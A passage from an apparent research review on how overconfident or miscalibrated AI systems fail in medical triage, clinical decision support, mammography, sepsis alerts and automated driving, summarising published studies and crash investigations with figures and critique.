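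ChatGPT Health also erred in the other direction, telling patients to see a doctor in 83 of the 128 responses where staying at home was correct. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few very mild and very severe cases, which would make answers in the middle more likely. Hedging could produce the same pattern, since choosing a middle level when the correct one is uncertain can avoid the largest errors. A wrong answer of "24 to 48 hours" therefore does not by itself show overconfidence.

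### Reassuring remarks and the crisis banner

Some variants mentioned that friends or family had played down the symptoms. In the borderline cases, 32 of 240 responses to variants with this remark gave a different recommendation from the one for the unaltered case, compared with 8 of 240 responses to variants without it. After adjustment for differences between cases, the odds of a change were almost twelve times as high with the remark.

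The reassuring remarks made borderline advice less stable, but the study does not show that they made it unsafe. Of the 40 changed recommendations, 21 became less urgent and 19 more urgent, and only 3 of the 480 borderline responses fell below the lowest acceptable level. In cases where the single correct level was a doctor within 48 hours or an emergency department, the chatbot under-triaged in 15 of 112 responses with a reassuring remark and 20 of 112 without, a difference that chance could explain. The study also found no clear effect of race, gender or obstacles to care, but there were too few errors to rule out a substantial one.

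The chatbot's suicide-crisis banner, which links to a helpline, was more erratic. It appeared in 41 of 224 responses to seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts. For one patient, it always appeared when the message contained only symptoms and history, but never when the message also included normal test results. The banner has no visible confidence score, so users cannot tell when it has failed.

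### Whether the chatbot's confidence revealed its errors

In the published peer review file, Ramaswamy and colleagues told a reviewer that the confidence scores requested by the prompt averaged 79.3% for correct triage answers and 76.1% for wrong ones. The standard deviations were about 8 points, so the two groups overlap heavily. If the scores are normally distributed, the AUROC is about 0.61, where 0.5 is chance. Among responses to the same vignette, higher confidence was not associated with correct answers. The researchers concluded that the score is not an informative signal of accuracy.

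Poor ranking does not imply overconfidence, and the chatbot was slightly underconfident overall. Its average confidence over all 960 responses was about 78.7%, while 81.3% of the answers were acceptable. This comparison is based on the reply's figures, but the reply does not make it.

That average combines two groups. ChatGPT Health was right in 96% of the borderline responses, where two answers counted as correct, but in only 66% of the responses with a single correct level. The averages and standard deviations in the reply imply that its average confidence in the second group was at least 70%, so it was overconfident there, though nearly three quarters of its errors in that group were over-triage.

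The reply gives no separate confidence figure for the 64 emergency responses. Even if their average confidence were 79%, compared with an accuracy of 48%, that would not prove overconfidence, because the researchers selected these cases by their correct answer. Suppose 100 patients report similar symptoms, and a program recommends with 79% confidence that each see a doctor within 48 hours. If that is right for 79 patients and the other 21 need the emergency department, the program is perfectly calibrated but wrong about every emergency, because its decision rule allows a 21% risk of an emergency.

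The study shows serious under-triage in one scenario and some in another, but it does not establish that overconfidence caused it. Applying the four-part test set out earlier would require data from a realistic mix of patients, showing how often cases were emergencies at each combination of recommendation and confidence.

### How much the question format matters

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". The company told Medical Economics that it built the chatbot for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. The test prompt ruled this out by telling the chatbot to choose a level even if it would normally ask for more information. Ramaswamy and colleagues answer that the chatbot is unlikely to do better with real patients, whose accounts are less complete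 and less orderly than the vignettes, but they had no data from real use to support this.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested the objection on other models because ChatGPT Health was not available in Australia, where they work. Their first study, released in March 2026, used 17 new scenarios and five models. The models saw each case either in the original exam-style format, where they had to choose a letter, or as an ordinary patient's message that they could answer freely. Accuracy was 63.6% in the exam format and 70.1% with patient messages.

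The asthma case showed a much larger effect. With identical medical content and 25 runs per format, GPT-5.2 recommended the emergency department 4 times when it had to choose a letter and 25 times when it could write freely. Gemini 3 Flash went from 6 to 25, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 25. Two Claude models made the right recommendation every time in both formats. Fraile Navarro and colleagues initially concluded that natural conversation restores the models' triage ability.

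They withdrew that general claim after a second, more faithful study. It tested six models from early 2026 on the basic variant of the 60 original vignettes, without the reassuring remarks or obstacles to care. A language model rewrote the vignettes as patients' messages without adding or removing facts, and a physician checked the result. This time the models were correct slightly less often when they answered the patients' messages in free text (78.7%) than when they answered the original prompt (81.8%). They did best when they had to answer the patients' messages with a single letter (84.4%).

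The next table shows how often the six models recommended the emergency department in the four vignettes that the 51.6% figure is based on. Two language models judged the free-text answers, and the table gives both counts where they disagreed.

| Vignette | Original prompt, letter | Original wording, free text | Patient's message, free text | Patient's message, letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with objective data | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
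| Ketoacidosis, symptoms and history only | 12 of 12 | 1 or 5 of 6 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, with objective data | 12 of 12 | 5 or 6 of 6 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms and history only | 4 of 12 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Under-triage rate | 16.7% | 35.4% | 50.0% | 20.8% |

The same models on the same four cases can thus appear to miss either a sixth or half of the emergencies. This is partly because the four-level scale has no step between "now" and "within 24 to 48 hours". In free text, the models typically told the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis to check their glucose and ketones, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or if they could not test. The judges had to score this advice as "within 24 to 48 hours". Across all 60 vignettes, about 60% of the free-text answers gave conditional advice of this kind.

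The exam format alone can't explain ChatGPT Health's errors in the asthma case with objective data. When given the original prompt word for word, all six models in the replication chose the emergency department in every run, whereas ChatGPT Health under-triaged 13 of 16 variants. A weaker model might explain the errors, since ChatGPT Health's underlying model appears in the original study's log as a version of GPT-5 mini, which is smaller and cheaper than most of the models in the replication.

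In the asthma case with symptoms and history only, other models made the same choice as ChatGPT Health in every format. But the correct answer is also most open to dispute in this case. The physician who audited some of the answers considered same-day care appropriate, while the three physicians in the original study had required the emergency department. The audit covered only 24 answers, and the physician who did it co-wrote the paper.

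Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore show that 51.6% should not be used as a general rate of missed emergencies for AI chatbots, but they don't show that the format alone caused the failures. Each format produced a new answer, so a change in score may reflect different advice, different scoring or both.

Another single-message test gave a much lower rate. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots under-triaged psychiatric emergencies in 23 of 415 responses (5.5%; 95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%). Using clinicians' consensus ratings instead of the triage levels set in advance raised the rate to 8.1%. The study covers different illnesses and models, so it doesn't contradict the asthma result, but it is further evidence that chatbot triage has no single failure rate.

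### When members of the public use a chatbot

Conditional advice is safe only if patients understand it, carry out the checks and act on the result. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested what people do with a chatbot's help by randomly assigning 1,298 UK adults to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, as a control group, whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. Participants imagined themselves in one or two of ten medical scenarios and chose among five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Each group provided 600 answers.

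When the models received the full scenario directly, they chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time on average. People using those models did so less than 44.2% of the time, which was not significantly different from the control group. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant medical condition compared with the chatbot users.

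Information was lost both from participants to the models and from the models to participants. The models named at least one relevant condition in more than 90% of cases when given the full scenario, but in only 66–73% of conversations with participants, partly because people left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with an incomplete description. Participants then had to choose among the models' suggestions, only about a third of which were correct, and fewer than 34.5% of their final answers included a relevant condition.

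These results weaken OpenAI's argument that follow-up conversation would fix the problem. Participants could exchange as many messages as they liked and still chose no better than people without a chatbot. But the experiment took place between August and October 2024, and the models are several generations old, so newer ones may produce better questions. The participants were also not ill, and people in pain might describe their symptoms more fully, or less well if they panic.

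Bean and colleagues did not compare the chatbots' confidence with their accuracy, so the experiment offers only anecdotes and can't show how much overconfidence contributed. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Two others described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

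When language models replaced the participants as patients, accuracy rose to 57.3%, and the results were only weakly related to how well real people did in each scenario. Benchmarks with simulated patients, such as EHR2Dial-Triage, may therefore overstate how well a chatbot would perform with the public.

### When clinicians receive wrong advice

Doctors, like patients, tend to accept wrong advice from software, which researchers call automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

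The physicians with flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Both groups received sound advice in three of the six cases, so if the whole gap came from the other three, the gap in those cases was about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from the loss of good advice rather than harm from bad advice.

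The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which the effect on radiologists was even larger. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Among inexperienced readers, accuracy was 79.7% with correct suggestions and 19.8% with wrong ones. Among very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Three errors in ten is probably far more than a hospital would tolerate, but rarer errors could also be harder to spot because readers would be less suspicious.

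In *Do as AI say*, physicians often failed to reject inaccurate advice whether they believed it came from software or from another person, so the label "AI" may not be what makes people defer. The physicians tended to agree with whatever advice they received, especially if they had less expertise in the task.

Other experiments found too little reliance on AI. Dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* mostly kept their own diagnosis. They kept it in 487 of the 569 cases where they were right and the AI was wrong, but changed it in only 139 of the 1,384 cases where they were wrong and the AI was right. An overconfident program would therefore have done these doctors little harm, but they also gained little from accurate advice. In the review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, 10 of 57 studies described over-reliance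 or related biases, while others described clinicians who ignored alerts or distrusted correct output.

The way researchers produce wrong advice affects the result. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), clinicians were right in about 25% of the cases where the AI was wrong, whether or not they had seen its answer. These cases were evidently hard for people too, so low accuracy on them does not prove that the AI misled anyone. Planted errors, as in the Pakistani trial, avoid this problem because the researchers choose which cases receive bad advice, but they may be more or less plausible than a real system's errors.

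Wrong advice can also leave clinicians overconfident. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the software suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% of the time when it suggested a wrong one. They were somewhat more confident with the software than without it, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance, and their confidence did not depend on whether the software was right. If wrong advice raises clinicians' confidence, asking them to double-check only the cases they are unsure about will miss some errors.

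### Whether displaying confidence helps

Showing people how likely advice is to be wrong might keep them from relying on it too much. The most direct evidence comes from a 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

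The ratings averaged scores from three language models of different families, so the trial does not show that displaying a model's own confidence would work. The advice needed an independent check, because a model's own confidence rating would have shown a green light for a wrong answer given with high confidence. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the case-by-case ratings together, so either could have produced the benefit.

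Other experiments suggest that clinicians respond more to low confidence than to high confidence. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer diagnosis, low scores made clinicians trust the system less, agree with it less often and take longer to reach a diagnosis. High scores raised trust slightly. The extra caution is useful if low scores mark the cases in which the system is likely to be wrong. If the scores were inflated, clinicians would lose the signal to slow down in those cases.

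A displayed confidence score can also have almost no effect on clinicians' own confidence. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians who saw the classifier's confidence and its explanations rated their own confidence at an average of 7.82 when the classifier's confidence was high and 7.69 when it was low. When the classifier's confidence was hidden, the averages were 7.54 and 7.47. Adding explanations raised clinicians' confidence by about 12%, far more than the difference between high and low classifier confidence.

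Explanations also mattered more than confidence scores outside medicine. In a question-answering task, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that the AI's confidence only weakly predicted whether people switched to its answer. Explanations that cited specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. A chatbot's fluent reasons may therefore sway a user even when its stated confidence is modest. The same paper cites a 2020 medical study by Tschandl and colleagues, in which AI assistance improved diagnostic accuracy more when it included confidence scores.

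Isolating the effect of overconfidence would require giving two groups the same advice, one with calibrated confidence scores and the other with inflated ones. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) comes close, with a calibrated and an overconfident assistant for the same non-medical task. It also distinguishes over-reliance, where people switch to a wrong recommendation, from under-reliance, where they reject a right one. But the overconfident assistant was right 64% of the time and the calibrated one 71%, which could partly explain any worse decisions people made with the overconfident assistant. The paper's medical diagnosis task used only a calibrated assistant.

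### Showing drivers that the car is unsure

A driver supervising an automated car has seconds to react and can't study an explanation, so a simple warning of uncertainty could be more useful to a driver than to a doctor. Two older simulator experiments support this. In one, *Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs for supporting trust calibration in autonomous driving* (Helldin, Falkman and colleagues, 2013), 59 Swedish drivers rode through snow in a simulated self-driving car. One group saw a continuous display of how well the car could cope. On average, these drivers took control faster when they needed to, even though they spent more time looking away from the road. They also trusted the system less than the other group.

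In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) used a simpler signal, a symbol that appeared when the automation was uncertain. Drivers who had the symbol kept a larger safety margin, measured as time to collision, when the automation failed. Unlike the Swedish drivers, they trusted the system more than the control group did. The two results are compatible if trust ratings depend on what the display shows, since drivers who often see that the car is having trouble in snow would trust it less, and drivers who are warned at the right moments could trust it more.

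In both experiments, the researchers controlled the simulated system, so they could make the warning match the system's real limits. A production car has to estimate its own uncertainty, and a display based on the scores of detected objects would show nothing unusual when the detector misses a vehicle. A driver who isn't looking, like the inattentive operator in the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, will miss even a correct warning on a screen. A warning may therefore also need a sound or vibration, and the car may need to slow down before the driver responds.

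## Hospital records and trials of deployed clinical systems

Hospital records cover real patients in far greater numbers than any experiment, but they contain only what staff noticed, did and wrote down. They are good evidence of how often a deployed system raises false alarms but weaker evidence of what it misses, and they rarely show whether overconfidence caused a miss.

### How often triage nurses are wrong

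Triage software should be judged against the nurses it assists. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.3 million adult visits to the 21 emergency departments of Kaiser Permanente Northern California between 2016 and 2020. By the study's definition, staff assigned the wrong level in 32.2% of visits, over-triaging 28.9% and under-triaging 3.3%.

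The definition is based on the care each patient later received. A patient assigned to level 3 counts as under-triaged if staff later gave a critical treatment, such as mechanical ventilation, and as over-triaged if the visit used fewer than two kinds of resources. The tests of language models instead compared the models' answers with the level that staff had recorded (for EHR2Dial-Triage) or with the judgement of three physicians (for ChatGPT Health).

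The 3.3% figure therefore can't be compared with the 34–62% of patients whom models under-triaged in EHR2Dial-Triage. That benchmark also deliberately included many severe cases, whereas only 18% of the Kaiser visits were at level 1 or 2. Of the patients who turned out to need a critical treatment, the nurses had put 34% at level 3 or below, which is a fairer figure to compare.

Hindsight makes the nurses look worse than they were, because a patient who deteriorated unexpectedly after triage counts as an error. It can also hide mistakes. If a nurse assigns level 4 to a patient with an unrecognised heart attack, and the patient goes home without any tests, the definition counts the visit as *over*-triaged because the patient used no resources. Sax and colleagues did not follow patients after they left. Nurses also record a level rather than a probability, so the study measures their error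 rate but not their overconfidence.

### What silence from a sepsis alarm meant

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to many US hospitals, released a program that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, counting a score of 6 or higher as an alert.

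The program generated alerts in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). Its AUROC was 0.63 and its calibration was poor. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom staff had not already given timely antibiotics. About 12% of patients with an alert had sepsis, so staff would have to evaluate eight patients to find one case, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

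Four in five patients never triggered an alert, and 5.4% of them had sepsis, compared with 6.6% of all patients. A patient without an alert was therefore only slightly less likely than average to have sepsis. Busy staff could easily take the lack of an alert as reassurance, but the study did not examine how they interpreted it. Any overconfidence would lie in that interpretation, because the program never labeled these patients safe. By Hoessly's check, a hospital willing to evaluate 19 patients to find one case would have done better to evaluate everyone than to rely on the alerts, if it had the staff.

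Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. The university attributes the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. The company identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to the moment a clinician intervened, so the program learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of this in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* by scoring the same program on 77,582 Michigan hospital stays, counting its predictions up to each of three points in time.

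| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until staff first acted as if they suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the program did no better than chance. Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of all stays, so an alert at that stage carried almost no information. Performance may have declined partly because less data is available early in a stay. But the program used antibiotic orders as an input, so some of its high scores reflected a suspicion that staff already had. When a warning could still have given staff new information, the program's score stayed below the threshold in four out of five cases.

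### The second version

Epic released a redesigned sepsis prediction program in 2022. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues followed 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, each of which had first tuned the program on its own past patients (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). To compare the sites, the researchers set each site's threshold at the score that caught 60% of the sepsis cases they analysed there.

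| Health system | AUROC | Score needed to catch 60% | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

The new version outperformed the old one everywhere, and it kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only predictions made before staff suspected sepsis. But a threshold that works at one hospital may fail at another. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases.

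Reading the scores as percentages would overestimate the risk of sepsis at all four sites. At MetroHealth, for example, every flagged patient had scored at least 35, but only 20% developed sepsis. This kind of error leads to false alarms rather than false reassurance. It may be unfair to call it miscalibration, since Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* that the score is not an absolute probability.

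The last column matters more for missed cases. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who became septic in that time. In practice, the program gives no usable warning for them. Counting them as missed would lower the share of cases caught at Michigan from 60% to 42%.

Tuttle and colleagues tested the new version at three hospitals around Boston without local tuning. They hid the scores from staff so that alerts could not influence treatment. At a threshold of 25, the program flagged 62% of sepsis cases and gave about six false alerts for every true one. Of the patients it did not flag, 1.5% developed sepsis, compared with 3.3% of all patients. The absence of an alert was thus more informative than with the original program, though it was far from ruling out sepsis.

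The program can also stop sending alerts for a reason unrelated to the patient's risk. After an alert that staff judge to be false, many hospitals mute further alerts for some hours, however high the score rises. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute and scored the program's predictions hour by hour, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Their explanation is that patients who later develop sepsis often trigger an early false alert, which then suppresses the correct one.

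### A trial that acted on low scores

Swedish researchers have tested having fewer radiologists read mammograms that an AI system scores as low risk. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden's breast screening programme. In the MASAI trial, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, half the women had this standard reading. For the other half, an AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*). About 90% of examinations went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

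The table combines results from Gommers and colleagues, group sizes from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, and detection rates from the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
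|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of known cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI-supported group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the difference was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers aimed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and narrowly did. AI support also reduced the reading workload by 44%.

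The rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5% comes mostly from extra cancers found at screening. Based on the reported rates, screening found roughly 340 cancers with AI support and 260 without, while interval cancers numbered 82 with AI support and 93 without. Two randomly chosen groups of this size should have similar numbers of cancers, so about 65 in the standard group may have gone unnoticed throughout the follow-up. These count as neither found nor missed, so the 73.8% excludes them. Some will have become dangerous later, and others might never have harmed anyone.

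Even so, this trial is the best evidence that acting on a score can be safe. It tested the score, the threshold and the radiologists together and counted cancers, so its result holds whether or not the score is calibrated. The trial does not isolate the effect of sending most examinations to one reader, because the AI system also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

A radiologist still looked at every examination, so the trial does not support skipping those with low scores. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, 26 of 1,254 cancers had the lowest possible score, and 23 of those were interval cancers, which the radiologists had not found at screening either. The trial's result also comes from a particular version of the software. In another Norwegian dataset, 87.1% of the cancers found at screening scored 10 with the version used in the Swedish trial and 93.5% with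 a newer one (*Performance across different versions*). An update can therefore change which women get a second reader, even if the rule for assigning one stays the same.

Google's mammography system needed a new threshold when it moved to new sites. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) first tested it on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services. It detected 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist. Both figures are lower than the Swedish ones, partly because the follow-up lasted 39 months, which gave more cancers time to appear. The system was then run on 9,266 current cases at 12 sites, without affecting anyone's care. These cases differed enough from the earlier ones that the threshold had to be recalibrated. If the software had gone straight into use, the problem would have affected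 patients before it was found.

### Missed bleeding on brain scans

In emergency radiology, AI software often determines which scans a radiologist sees first. The review *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* describes one hospital deployment that cut the median time to detect bleeding in the skull from 512 minutes to 19. It also cites a pooled analysis of queue-sorting software for brain bleeding, blocked brain arteries, clots in the lungs and collapsed lungs, in which sensitivity and specificity were above 80%. If the software misses a bleed, the scan stays in the ordinary queue and may wait longer than it would have without the software if other patients' scans move ahead of it.

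*Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* reports that key studies from clinical practice put the sensitivity of brain-bleed software between 92% and 98.1%. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool* (2025) unusually also reports what happened to patients whose bleeds the software missed. It missed 11 bleeds after head injuries, all low on a severity scale. An 83-year-old with the most serious one was observed for four days and went home without an intervention. Two other patients died in hospital. A 95-year-old died 20 days after admission from a massive stroke caused by a blocked artery, and a 101-year-old died from a lung complication of COVID-19. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the software's errors harmed anyone. The software also found a bleed that the radiologist's report had missed.

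Other studies count misses less completely. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (2026) covers 3,902 head scans, each read by two radiologists and three programs. The programs caught 24 bleeds that the first radiologist had missed, eight of which the second had also missed. But the researchers rechecked only the 385 scans on which at least one reader or program had flagged a possible bleed. If all five missed a bleed, that scan is among the other 3,517 and counts as a correct negative. *Clinical Impact of an AI Decision Support System* is even more limited because nobody re-evaluated the 2,018 scans that the software had called negative. It can show how often an alarm is right, but not how many bleeds the software misses.

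It is also unclear how far radiologists rely on a negative result from the software. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* describes a study in which they took about a minute longer to read scans on which the software had missed a bleed. They may have noticed that the result conflicted with what they saw and looked again, or those scans may have been harder to read, but either way they still examined the scans themselves.

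### Symptom checkers and an improbable trial

Software that advises patients before they see a clinician has spread much faster than the evidence about it. Rwanda's national service handled nearly 3.9 million AI-supported triage consultations between 2019 and 2023. Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, searched for prospective studies of such tools with real patients and found four. All four tested fixed rules or decision trees, so they provide no evidence about language models.

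Rates of under-triage ranged from 2% to 17.2%, but the studies defined it differently. In the Finnish study, which had the highest rate, the tool gave less urgent advice than the nurse in 151 of 877 cases. The researchers classed most of these as harmless and reported that 97.6% of the tool's advice was safe. A Dutch study had 4,456 respondents but compared the app's advice with a nurse's for only 126 of them. None of the four studies assessed adverse events systematically or followed patients long term.

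In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management*, Boğa (2026) randomised 18,000 patients at a busy emergency department to AI-supported triage or one of two conventional systems. Boğa reported that AI support lowered the odds of dying in the department by 61% (95% confidence interval 53% to 68%) compared with the Manchester Triage System, one of the conventional systems.

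That result is hard to believe. If it comes from a simple comparison of two groups of 6,000, an interval that narrow requires about 500 deaths, or more than 4% of the patients. At the four US health systems in the sepsis study, 0.4% to 1.6% of visits ended in death at any point in the hospital stay. The trial needs replication before anyone relies on it.

### Outcomes that never reach the record

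If a program's advice wrongly reassures a patient, the patient may recover without treatment, go to another hospital or die at home. The advice will look correct unless someone links those events to the original visit. Even when patients stay in hospital, a miss can go unrecorded. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as septic only if staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If a low score persuaded staff that neither was necessary, and nobody treated the infection later, a patient with sepsis would count as a correct negative. The program could therefore appear more accurate as staff placed more trust in its low scores.

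Treatment can create the opposite problem by making an accurate program look overconfident. Suppose a program correctly flags 100 patients as having a 50% risk of deteriorating without treatment. Staff treat all 100 and prevent 30 of the 50 expected deteriorations, so the hospital's records show that only 20% of the flagged patients deteriorated. If the hospital recalibrated the program to match that rate and treated only patients with a risk above 25%, it would stop treating similar patients, and 50 of every 100 would deteriorate.

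Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose a correction:

true rate among flagged patients = observed rate − (effect of the program on the overall rate) / (share of patients flagged).

In the example, ten of the 900 unflagged patients also deteriorate. The overall rate is therefore 3% with the program and would have been 6% without it, an effect of −3 percentage points. The correction gives 20% + 3%/0.1 = 50%, the original figure.

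The effect is hard to measure. Hospitals could do so by hiding the program's output for randomly chosen patients, but Ansari and colleagues note that this becomes ethically doubtful once staff depend on the program. Their alternative estimates the effect of treatment from past records, but it works only if those records include everything that influenced both treatment and outcome. It also handles only one prediction per patient, so it doesn't fit a sepsis score that updates every 15 minutes.

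Their method also assumes that a program changes care only through its alerts. If so, the observed rate of deterioration among unflagged patients needs no correction. But if staff take the absence of an alert as reassurance and watch those patients less closely, the assumption fails for the patients whom overconfidence puts at risk.

Incident reports don't reliably fill these gaps, even though they start from a patient who came to harm. *Methodologies for generating and evaluating clinical and performance evidence*, a review of how medical devices are evaluated, lists their weaknesses: many incidents go unreported, details are missing, problems come to light late, and nobody knows how many patients used the device without trouble. Missed findings are especially unlikely to be reported, because someone must first learn that the patient was ill and then connect the illness to what the software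 failed to flag.

If a hospital kept only the triage level or the fact that no alert appeared, an investigator can't use a report of a missed case to show overconfidence, because the classifier may have misjudged the risk or the threshold may have been badly set. Hospitals therefore need to store every score, including low scores that led to no action, and the software version that produced it.

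## Crash and defect investigations of automated vehicles

Automated cars record what their sensors detect and what their software does, so investigators can often reconstruct a crash to within a fraction of a second. Their reports are good evidence of how a perception error leads to a dangerous action, but weaker evidence of overconfidence, because the official accounts of the cases below include no confidence scores. The four-part test is still useful because it helps distinguish software that misjudged a risk from software that followed a bad rule.

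### Tempe: a pedestrian whose label kept changing

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 70 km/h with an operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent US agency, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. The table condenses the timeline in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

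| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
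| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Withholds braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |

The car first detected the woman from about 107 metres away and tracked her until the crash, but it failed to predict her path. The prediction depended on how the software classified her. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. Each time the classification changed, the software also discarded the object's earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that she was walking across the road.

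ATG's driving system never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only if it continuously classified someone as a pedestrian and measured their movement. ATG knew people crossed this way, because it trained its operators to watch for them. This part of the failure was due to the system's lack of competence, since its engineers had left out something pedestrians ordinarily do.

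The software may also have been overconfident. For about four seconds, every path it predicted for the woman stayed out of the car's way, and the car held its speed. That implies high confidence that the lane would stay clear, which the unstable labels hardly justified. However, NTSB's timeline lists categories, paths and speeds, but no probabilities. The second part of the test would also require knowing how often objects with equally unstable labels moved into the car's lane. ATG's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, so the company may have had the data to calculate this rate, but NTSB's account does not give it.

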